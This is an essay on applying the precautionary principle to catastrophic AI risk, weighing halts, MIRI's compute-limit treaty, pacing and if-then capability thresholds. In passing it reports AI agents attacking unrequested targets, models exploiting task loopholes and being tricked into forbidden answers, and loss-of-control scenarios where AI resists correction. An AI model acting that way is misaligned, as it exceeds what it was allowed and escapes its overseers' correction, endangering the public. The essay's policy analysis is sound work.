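# Precaution and catastrophic AI risk: when to act before the evidence is in, and which risks to put first

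## What the precautionary principle says and why it is applied to AI

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about what to do when an activity might cause serious harm and scientists cannot yet tell whether it will. The name translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. In the 1970s, West German lawmakers banned certain substances they suspected of damaging the environment, although the evidence was inconclusive. The idea later spread into environmental treaties, food safety and public health. Legal scholars and policy writers now argue over whether it should also govern the most capable AI systems.

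Suppose a company has trained a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). Some of the company's tests suggest that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and others suggest that it could not. A proper study would take a year, but the company wants to release the model next month. Before the study ends, the company must decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back, and the government must decide whether to intervene. If the government waits for the results, it allows the company to release the model in the meantime.

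Supporters of precaution argue against waiting for proof because regulators have often disregarded early warnings when nobody had proved a causal link. The standard example, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is asbestos. By the time researchers established its connection with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The precautionary principle is applied to AI because many of the people who build it think it could do enormous harm. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation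 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper in favour of a treaty, collects several estimates of the danger. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given 10 to 25% for something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

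These figures do not measure the same thing, and none of them is based on a record of past cases. The survey answers are conditional on a technology that did not exist at the time, and most respondents gave a probability below 10%. The figures do show that the worry is common in the field, which is a reason to consider precaution but does not settle whether it is justified. Other experts reject the premise. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, a tool that people can keep under control. They warn that if this view is right, drastic interventions would make matters much worse.

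Some of the disagreement arises because people use terms loosely. A *catastrophic risk* is the chance of very large-scale harm, but writers differ on how large, so an estimate of the risk means little unless it states the threshold used. An *existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These two terms describe how bad an outcome would be, whereas *misuse* and *loss of control* describe how it would come about. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or with a biological weapon. In loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. Either could be catastrophic without being existential.

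### Rio, Wingspread and Brussels

The best-known wording of the principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. This wording applies to states, and only "according to their capabilities", and it rules out one reason for inaction without requiring any action. The philosophers Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions still complies, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason.

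Suppose we stretch Rio to cover harms from AI. The company with the conflicting virus tests would have no new duty. The government could no longer reply that the science is unsettled, but it could still reply that a restriction would cost too much. This is *weak* precaution, which permits action before proof of harm and does not require it. (Elsewhere in the same declaration the United Nations asked for more: Principle 17 calls for impact assessments of proposed activities that are likely to do significant environmental harm, and Principle 13 for national law on liability and compensation.)

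In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger version of the principle than Rio's. Under their version, "precautionary measures should be taken" when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Unlike Rio, it does not require the damage to be serious or irreversible. It makes the proponent prove the activity safe instead of leaving the public to prove it dangerous. Those who apply the principle must do so openly and democratically, involve the people whom the activity may affect, and consider every alternative, even doing nothing.

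This is *strong* precaution because it requires action and makes the proponent show that the activity is safe. The company would have to act before release rather than wait for a critic to prove the model dangerous. Because its own tests conflict, it might well fail to prove the model safe. It is unclear how much the company would have to do because, as Turner and Hartzell complain, the drafters never specified who must take the measures, who must pay for them or how much precaution is too much. Under the older and stricter World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. It is hard to see how any developer of a frontier model could meet that standard.

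The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is closer to a procedure than to a rule. Officials may invoke the principle only once they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and scientists have evaluated it, and only if the evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. A credible minority of scientists can be enough. Whether to act is then an "eminently political" decision, and doing nothing may be a legitimate answer. If officials do act, the Commission holds them to conditions:

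- Proportionality: the measure must fit the level of protection that society has chosen, without aiming at zero risk, and officials must consider less restrictive alternatives. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response.
- Consistency: the measure should resemble those already in force in comparable fields where the data are complete. Officials must also treat comparable situations alike.
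- Examination of costs and benefits: officials compare action with inaction over the short and the long term, and give public health more weight than economic considerations.
- Review: the measure stays in place while the data remain inconclusive and the risk too high for society to accept. Research continues in the meantime, and officials revise the measure when the findings change.

The Commission's approach to the burden of proof depends on the product. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must already prove that their products are safe before selling them. For most other products, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger, though authorities may shift the burden to the producer case by case, according to the European Union's summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*.

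Under this procedure a regulator would first have the model evaluated. It might then limit access to vetted users, order the company to carry out the missing study, and lift or tighten the restriction when the results came in. It could still ban the model if nothing milder gave enough protection. Consistency with comparable fields would matter a great deal, because the regulator would demand proof of safety before release if it compared the model to medicines, but very little if it compared it to ordinary software.

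These texts were not written with AI in mind. A man-made epidemic is plainly a harm to human health, so misusing AI to cause one fits Wingspread and the European Commission's guidelines well enough. Loss of control fits less well, because the Commission's model of risk assessment comes from toxicology. Scientists relate a dose to an effect and estimate how many people are exposed, which nobody can do for an AI system that evades its operators. However, the Commission adds that the lack of a quantifiable dose-response relationship should not justify inaction.

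### How bad, how sure, and what to do

In a 2002 paper that Turner and Hartzell build on, the philosopher Neil Manson identified three parts that all versions of the precautionary principle share. A damage condition specifies the harm. A knowledge condition specifies how much we must know about the causal link between the activity and the harm. A remedy specifies what to do if an activity meets both conditions. Changing any part produces a different principle, so two people who both favour precaution about AI may agree on very little. One may want all training stopped because extinction is conceivable, and the other may want extra monitoring once tests show that a model helps with weapons.

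The knowledge condition causes most of the difficulty. Manson considered a version he called the catastrophe principle, in which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to warrant precaution. He compared it to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended Christian belief as a precaution against eternal punishment, and his critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God punishes those who believe out of prudence. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. The argument that we must stop building AI because it might conceivably kill everyone has this defect, since we can as easily conceive of a disaster that only advanced AI could avert. (The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a broader charge, that strong precaution forbids every option, including inaction.) Someone who wants to halt AI on precautionary grounds therefore needs evidence that the danger is more than conceivable.

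Turner and Hartzell observe that if the knowledge condition demands too much evidence, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was devised for. David Resnik, whose proposal the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, seeks a middle standard. He would have us take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and "plausible", meaning that they are supported by scientific arguments such as analogy, precedent or coherence with what we already know. He does not require a probability. That seems the right kind of standard for AI, though the dispute then becomes whether a given analogy is a good one.

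Choosing a remedy is no simpler. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from the activity, preventing the harm (making it less likely), mitigating it (making it smaller), and repairing it afterwards under arrangements made in advance. For a frontier model, these might mean not releasing it, building in refusals of dangerous requests, limiting who can use it, and setting up a compensation fund. Choosing the most effective one requires understanding how the harm would come about, which is uncertain. Abstaining requires the least understanding, which may be part of its appeal to people who think nobody understands these systems, but it works only if rival developers abstain too.

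### Acting early or acting informed

Decision theorists separate three states of knowledge that everyday speech runs together, and the European Environment Agency lists confusion over such terms among the obstacles to a shared understanding of the principle. They speak of *risk* when they know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, as an insurer can for house fires. Under *uncertainty* they know the outcomes but have no probabilities, or only vague ones. Under *ignorance* they do not even have a complete list of outcomes. (In "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" the word has its ordinary, looser meaning.)

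The company with the virus tests faces uncertainty, because everyone can describe an epidemic but nobody can say how likely this model is to contribute to one. Loss of control is nearer to ignorance, because the systems may act in ways that no one has thought of. Bengio's 20% has the form of a risk estimate but lacks the data that normally support one. Even with good data, estimates can vary widely depending on the assumptions used. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, cite estimates for furans and dioxins, two families of toxic chemicals, that differed by a factor of 1,600 on the same experimental evidence. Some theorists would use rough probabilities anyway, and others prefer rules that need none, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

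Waiting would bring better evidence, but the technology would become harder to change in the meantime. David Collingridge of the University of Aston described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. Once the effects are apparent, the technology is entrenched and change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming". Open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes for anyone to run, are an extreme case. The developer can cancel the release at any time before publication, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards, when outsiders are only beginning to find out what the model can do.

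Collingridge's own advice was to proceed in small steps, keep technologies flexible and decisions decentralised, and arrange things so that mistakes do little harm and people learn from them quickly, although others often take his dilemma as an argument for precaution. His advice is good as long as mistakes do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI leaves time for this sort of learning. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that benefits and risks arise mainly when organisations put AI to use, which takes decades, and that regulators can respond along the way, as they did when they curbed automated trading after the "flash crash" of 2010. This argument depends on harm coming mainly from widespread use. If a model can do great damage in the hands of its first few users, or before its developer has released it, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not prevent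 that damage.

### Four ways of governing a new technology

Precaution is one of several ways to govern a new technology. Marchant and Stevens, who teach law at Arizona State University, sort these approaches by whether they operate before or after harm occurs, and by whether they lean towards permitting or prohibiting the technology.

| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Risk analysis: a new chemical | Precaution: genetic modification of a flu virus |
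| After harm | Resilience: artificial intelligence | Liability: an accident with a self-driving car |

Risk analysis means estimating the danger from the available science and reducing it to an acceptable level. It lets regulators compare very different hazards, but it fails when data are lacking. Precaution, as Marchant and Stevens understand it, restricts a technology until someone has shown it to be safe; they object that its advocates usually ignore the harm done by forgoing the technology. Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it. It deals with actual injuries, compensates victims and deters carelessness, but the victims have to prove causation and the firm may be bankrupt by then. Its place in the prohibitive column is a little odd, since Marchant and Stevens credit it with not suppressing products that turn out to be harmless. Resilience is the capacity to limit harm when it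 occurs and to recover from it. Its tools include monitoring, redundant systems and "kill switches", which people prepare in advance and use only when something goes wrong.

The paper recommends a mixture, with less precaution where resilience is strong and more where the likely harm is serious and irreversible. It puts AI under resilience because the dangers of superintelligence seemed "diffuse and distant". That classification depends on a judgement made in 2017, six years before the heads of three leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction. The paper puts the modified flu virus under precaution because its escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. Anyone who thinks that a frontier model resembles the virus can accept the whole scheme and still put AI under precaution. A kill switch also doesn't solve loss of control, which by definition means that people can no longer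 stop the system.

The main proposals for AI fit this scheme fairly well. A halt until developers show that their systems are safe is strong precaution. Thresholds require a developer to add safeguards or stop once a model shows a stated capability. They combine precaution with risk analysis, because test results determine when the restriction begins. Disclosure and monitoring supply missing data for risk analysis and the early warnings needed for resilience. Advocates of liability and resilience face an added difficulty, because nobody can sue over extinction or recover from it. They have to argue that extinction is very unlikely, or that the incentives and defences they propose would stop the harm well short of it.

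## The case for halting or slowing development until safety is shown

People who want to halt AI development argue for acting before the evidence is in mainly because humanity could not recover from extinction. They expect conclusive proof of the danger, if it ever comes, to come only with the disaster. They conclude that developers should stop, or at least slow down, until someone has shown that their next systems are safe.

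### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) gave this position a mathematical form in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They were arguing against genetically modified crops, but their reasoning applies to any technology that might do irreversible global harm. They borrowed the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance. A gambler can recover from losing half his money but not from losing all of it, because he has nothing left to bet.

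If each trial of a risky activity carries a probability *p* of an unrecoverable loss, the chance of surviving *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, a single trial may look acceptable, but the chance of survival falls to about 60% after 50 trials and about 8% after 250. However small *p* is, survival becomes less likely as the trials continue. Taleb and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to judge each trial as a one-off, because whatever makes one trial seem reasonable will do the same for the next.

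Taleb and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis fails in such cases. They measure harm by the amount of destruction and how long it lasts, so permanent destruction counts as infinite harm. Any chance of infinite harm, however small, then outweighs every finite benefit. By this reasoning, a one-in-a-trillion risk is as unacceptable as a 10% risk, which is the same problem that Manson's catastrophe principle has. Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, such as the natural variations that the Earth has survived for three billion years, but advanced AI has no comparable record. The survival formula is the better argument to test because it doesn't rely on infinite harm.

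Applied to AI, each new frontier model would count as a trial. Taleb and colleagues reserve their principle for harm that spreads through a connected system and that nobody can reverse, and AI that escaped human control could well fit that description. But the formula also assumes that the risk per model is real and does not shrink quickly as developers learn. If the first model carries a 1% risk and each later one half the risk of its predecessor, the risks add up to only about 2%, and humanity has a 98% chance of surviving any number of models. If the risk instead grows by a twentieth with each model, because each is more capable than the last, the chance of surviving 50 of them is about 12%. (Holding back must also carry no comparable risk of its own.)

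Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks developers can make the risk very small if they train models carefully, examine what goes on inside them and hold them back when something looks wrong. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Amodei is right that the probability isn't fixed. But to answer the ruin argument, he would have to show that safety work lowers the risk faster than growing capabilities raise it, and nobody can measure either.

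### Who has to prove what

Like the Wingspread drafters, Taleb and colleagues put the burden of proof on the proponent, but only where people suspect severe global harm. In those cases they demand "scientific near-certainty" of safety. Going ahead with an unsafe technology is a worse error than halting a safe one, because we may have no chance to correct it, whereas halting a safe technology loses us some of its benefits for a time.

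*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, argues that AI developers are far from meeting such a burden. An automated process, rather than an engineer, sets a model's billions or trillions of numerical weights, and nobody can reliably tell from them how the model will act in unfamiliar situations. Developers still cannot stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stop models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks. MIRI's researchers consider these problems much easier than controlling a system more intelligent than its makers.

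Advocates of halting or slowing AI development also point out that societies already impose strict safeguards on nuclear power and other industries, for risks far less deadly than extinction and hundreds of times less likely than the 10% chance many experts give it. I find this comparison more persuasive than an appeal to infinite harm, because AI companies would only have to meet a standard that other industries already meet. The comparison's weak point is the 10% figure, which summarizes opinions, whereas nuclear engineers can calculate much of their risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves.

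A stricter burden of proof may be impossible to meet. Taleb and colleagues themselves hold that controlled experiments cannot reveal every consequence of changing a complex system, so assurances of harmlessness are unreliable. If developers must show that a system is almost certainly safe, and no experiment can show this, the requirement amounts to a ban. The statement on superintelligence that tens of thousands of people signed in October 2025 sets a somewhat softer test. It calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for letting them proceed. Such a consensus is possible in principle, but scientists do not yet agree on how serious the danger is, let alone on what would remove it.

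Yoshua Bengio and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion from the precautionary principle in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They trace the danger largely to agency, a system's capacity to plan and act toward goals, because an agent may acquire goals that nobody intended and resist correction. They propose developing a non-agentic "Scientist AI" instead. It would form theories to explain data and answer questions about them, stating how uncertain it was, and it could also act as a check on AI agents. This would sacrifice less than a general halt because people could still use AI for research. But developers can turn a system that answers questions into an agent by letting it use tools and feeding the results back to it. Someone would have to prevent this, which would be difficult because the leading companies now sell agents.

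### Whether international law already requires action

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to act, in which case advocates of precaution would not need to wait for a new treaty. They claim that precaution is a general principle of international law that has grown beyond its environmental origins and now covers threats to human existence. Human rights law also obliges states to protect life. Together, these premises would require states to regulate AI even though scientists disagree about the probability of extinction. According to the paper, neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's convention on AI addresses that risk directly.

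Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle, and international courts have been wary of it. In a 1998 case on hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal body thought it unnecessary, and probably imprudent, to decide whether precaution had become general law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice, ruling on pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, accepted that a precautionary approach might help interpret a treaty but denied that it reversed the burden of proof. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea went further in 2011. It saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty, and treated precaution as part of the care that states must take when they sponsor deep-sea mining.

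The right to life is a stronger basis for the argument. In 2018 the United Nations Human Rights Committee interpreted it as requiring states to take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies, as long as these measures do not impose disproportionate burdens. But governments can dispute whether extinction by AI is foreseeable in this sense. China has also signed but never ratified the treaty that the committee interprets.

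Some duty to take care therefore seems defensible, though a general legal duty of precaution remains unsettled. Even if the whole argument succeeded, states would have to reduce the risk but could choose how. A government could claim to comply by requiring tests or incident reports, so the argument gives little support for a halt in particular.

### What a halt would involve

MIRI's researchers published their draft agreement in November 2025, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and use sanctions if that failed.

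The coalition would begin by limiting how much computation can be used to train a model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low enough that nobody could lawfully train DeepSeek's R1 model again. The Chinese company used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, which it released in January 2025. People could still use existing AI. MIRI's researchers chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model.

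Inspectors would enforce the limit by controlling AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would first locate existing chips using supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Owners would then have to keep any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The coalition would also track new chips as they left the factory. If an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week but take roughly two years to reach the upper one, so cheating on that scale would be possible but very slow.

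Controlling chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. The coalition would therefore also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. It would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. If sanctions and export controls failed to stop a project, the coalition could disrupt it.

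The halt would end once people could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades. MIRI's researchers concede that it would have drawbacks, including forgone benefits, the loss of the American lead, some risk of authoritarian abuse and the possibility that inspections would expose sensitive information. They accept these because they consider the alternative worse.

### Could anyone verify it, and would it ever end?

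Members of a research group that studied a global pause respond, in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, to the common objection that a halt would fail because the United States and China would each expect the other to cheat. They point out that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Anyone who cheated by training a model well beyond today's frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade the world that the chips were doing something else.

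The group proposes a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can run only approved models, for instance by building a model's weights into the circuits. Owners would retire their older chips as the new ones became available. Inspectors would have less need to work out what a general-purpose chip was doing, but they would still have to watch the older chips for years. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more.

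These replies are fairly convincing about large data centres but much less so about algorithms. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, after ten years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 10^27 today. The research restrictions are meant to prevent this, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can detect new algorithms. MIRI's researchers admit that new development methods could make their agreement less effective, and they think it will become harder to verify the longer governments wait. A halt might therefore gain a good deal of time but not hold indefinitely.

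Other critics fear that a halt would never end. Its advocates reply that it would end when developers met the safety condition, and that governments could adjust the thresholds as they learned more. The group writing in Mint also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" for chips capable of training AI models. During the halt, researchers could study existing models, which is more useful than it once was. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the relevant problems, but he calls current models a "gold mine" of insight.

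The reply is incomplete because a stated condition is useful only if people can tell when developers have met it. Neither "broad scientific consensus" nor "safely" has a defined test. Researchers would also have to argue from weaker systems, because the ones whose safety is in question would not exist during the halt. Anyone who proposes a temporary halt ought to say in advance what evidence would end it and who would judge that evidence. Otherwise, the critics have good reason to doubt that it would be temporary.

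### Prohibition and pacing

People who want to prohibit superintelligence and people who want to slow its development often cite the same dangers, but they would give developers very different instructions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Their argument is not strictly precautionary, since they claim to know what would happen. Signatories of the October 2025 statement can support a prohibition while doubting that disaster is likely. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now and not wait for another warning shot.

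In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter calling for "pacing the frontier", and Amodei took up the phrase in September. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have, but he says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes three steps:

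- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent this.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But in his second essay, published in November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose great benefits. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

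The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. A driver who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is still in danger and ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström concludes from the second essay that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. The comparison works if developers get no warning before losing control of AI. If tests or failures that do limited damage warn them, going slower gives them time to react. The disagreement about speed is therefore partly about whether there would be warning signs before a loss of control.

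Amodei's proposals for legislation somewhat narrow the gap between pacing and prohibition. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. He would also let regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A regulator with these powers could impose a halt, but developers could generally proceed until it did, whereas a prohibition would stop them until they had made their case.

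### What companies and governments have done

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on the same day the leaders of OpenAI, which had paused some of its work in September, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards before each successive limit. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who considers six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

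Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger still believes some delay took place, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in an October stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check such claims better, and Anthropic says it has begun working with some. Even if everything happened as announced, the company postponed a training run by weeks, which is far short of stopping until it has shown its models are safe.

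US lawmakers have proposed something much closer to a halt. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a federal AI department. It would also pause work on models trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's upper limit, until the department had enough staff and had issued safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill's definition of superintelligence, which courts would have to interpret, covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities "across most fields". Both versions of the bill remained in committee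 in late 2026, and Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January.

The Democrats' large victory in the November elections improved the prospects for AI legislation, but probably not enough for a halt. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. Democrats hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

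The United States and China, on which MIRI's plan depends, have at least begun to talk. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and in November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. They did not put the November agreement in a written statement, and the published accounts mention no limit on training. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that does not depend on either government. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and members of the European Union could require AI companies to accept safety tests and independent audits as a condition of entering their markets. LaForge and Orr want these countries to prepare a common position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

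## The case for thresholds that trigger safeguards

Supporters of thresholds would let developers continue if they promise in advance to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, once a model shows a stated capability. A general halt would stop developers before anyone had built a model known to be dangerous. Supporters call the developers' promise an *if-then commitment*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later compared twelve such policies.

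People can accept an if-then commitment without agreeing on when dangerous models will arrive, which is part of its appeal. Someone who expects them next year also expects strict safeguards next year, while someone who thinks they will never arrive expects the commitment to require little more than some testing. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR, makes this argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which goes through one commitment in detail.

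### From threat to safeguard

Karnofsky's example is a model that could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A developer who made the commitment would go through five steps:

1. Describe the threat. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model that advised as well as an expert would supply the knowledge to anyone with access to it.
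2. Set the capability threshold. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant experience. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance (more than 10%, for instance) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.
3. Test how close the model is to the threshold.
4. Apply the safeguards. The developer releases the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and stores its weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them.
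5. Stop if the safeguards are not ready. Until they are, the developer does not release the model or even store it. In practice this probably means pausing development once tests show that the threshold is near.

Testing for dangerous capabilities is difficult. Ideally, researchers would compare how many novices could make the weapon with the model's help and how many could with only textbooks and search engines, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can set similar laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, but such trials are slow and expensive, so in 2024 developers mostly tested whether a model could answer difficult questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails these tests is unlikely to replace an expert, but one that passes may have memorised the answers, or may state the facts correctly without being able to guide a beginner through the work. Results also depend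 on how hard the testers try, because a different prompt or an extra tool can bring out abilities that a first test missed. Karnofsky therefore recommends that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is close, without waiting for a clear demonstration.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A threshold of this kind is based on what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish it from a risk threshold, which limits harm, for example by setting a maximum probability for a disaster of a given size. A risk threshold is closer to what people care about, since a very capable model in a secure laboratory may endanger fewer people than a weaker one that anybody can download.

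An invented example shows how a government might set such a limit. Suppose it will tolerate an average of at most 100 deaths a year from epidemics that people cause with the help of AI, and suppose that such an epidemic would kill a million people. Dividing 100 by a million gives a tolerable probability of 1 in 10,000 per year. (The government might well choose a stricter figure, since people tend to fear one huge disaster more than the same number of scattered deaths. It would also have to divide the allowance among developers.)

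Checking whether developers keep within the limit is much harder. It would take about 30,000 years without an epidemic to show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly probability is below 1 in 10,000, so an analyst would have to build an estimate from its parts. If ten people a year make a serious attempt, one in a hundred of them gets past the model's safeguards, and one in a hundred of those succeeds with the model's help, the expected rate is 10 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one epidemic in 1,000 years, ten times the limit. But all three numbers are guesses. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from one epidemic in a million years to one every year, and the analyst cannot say whether the developer has complied.

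Koessler and colleagues observe that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, and that risk thresholds can still help people decide where to set capability thresholds. The two kinds of threshold are hard to separate completely. Whether a 10% chance of success is the right trigger in Karnofsky's example depends on how many people would try, so anyone who picks the number has already made a rough judgement of risk. That judgement can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. For example, if governments restricted access to synthetic DNA, expert advice might no longer be enough to make some of these weapons.

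### When a danger cannot be ruled out

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company with the conflicting virus tests is in this position, and an if-then commitment will help it only if the commitment also covers mixed results. Under a precautionary commitment, the developer applies the safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule the capability out, rather than waiting for tests to prove it.

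Anthropic's experience with biology is much like the imaginary company's. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity" in explaining a revision of its policy. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic has applied its stricter safeguards in such cases. These safeguards, first activated in May 2025, include automated filters that block dangerous questions and answers.

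OpenAI followed the same rule two months later. It treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. In December 2025, the company extended this caution to cyberattacks (Coulton, 2025), writing in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it would plan as though every new model might reach High in cybersecurity.

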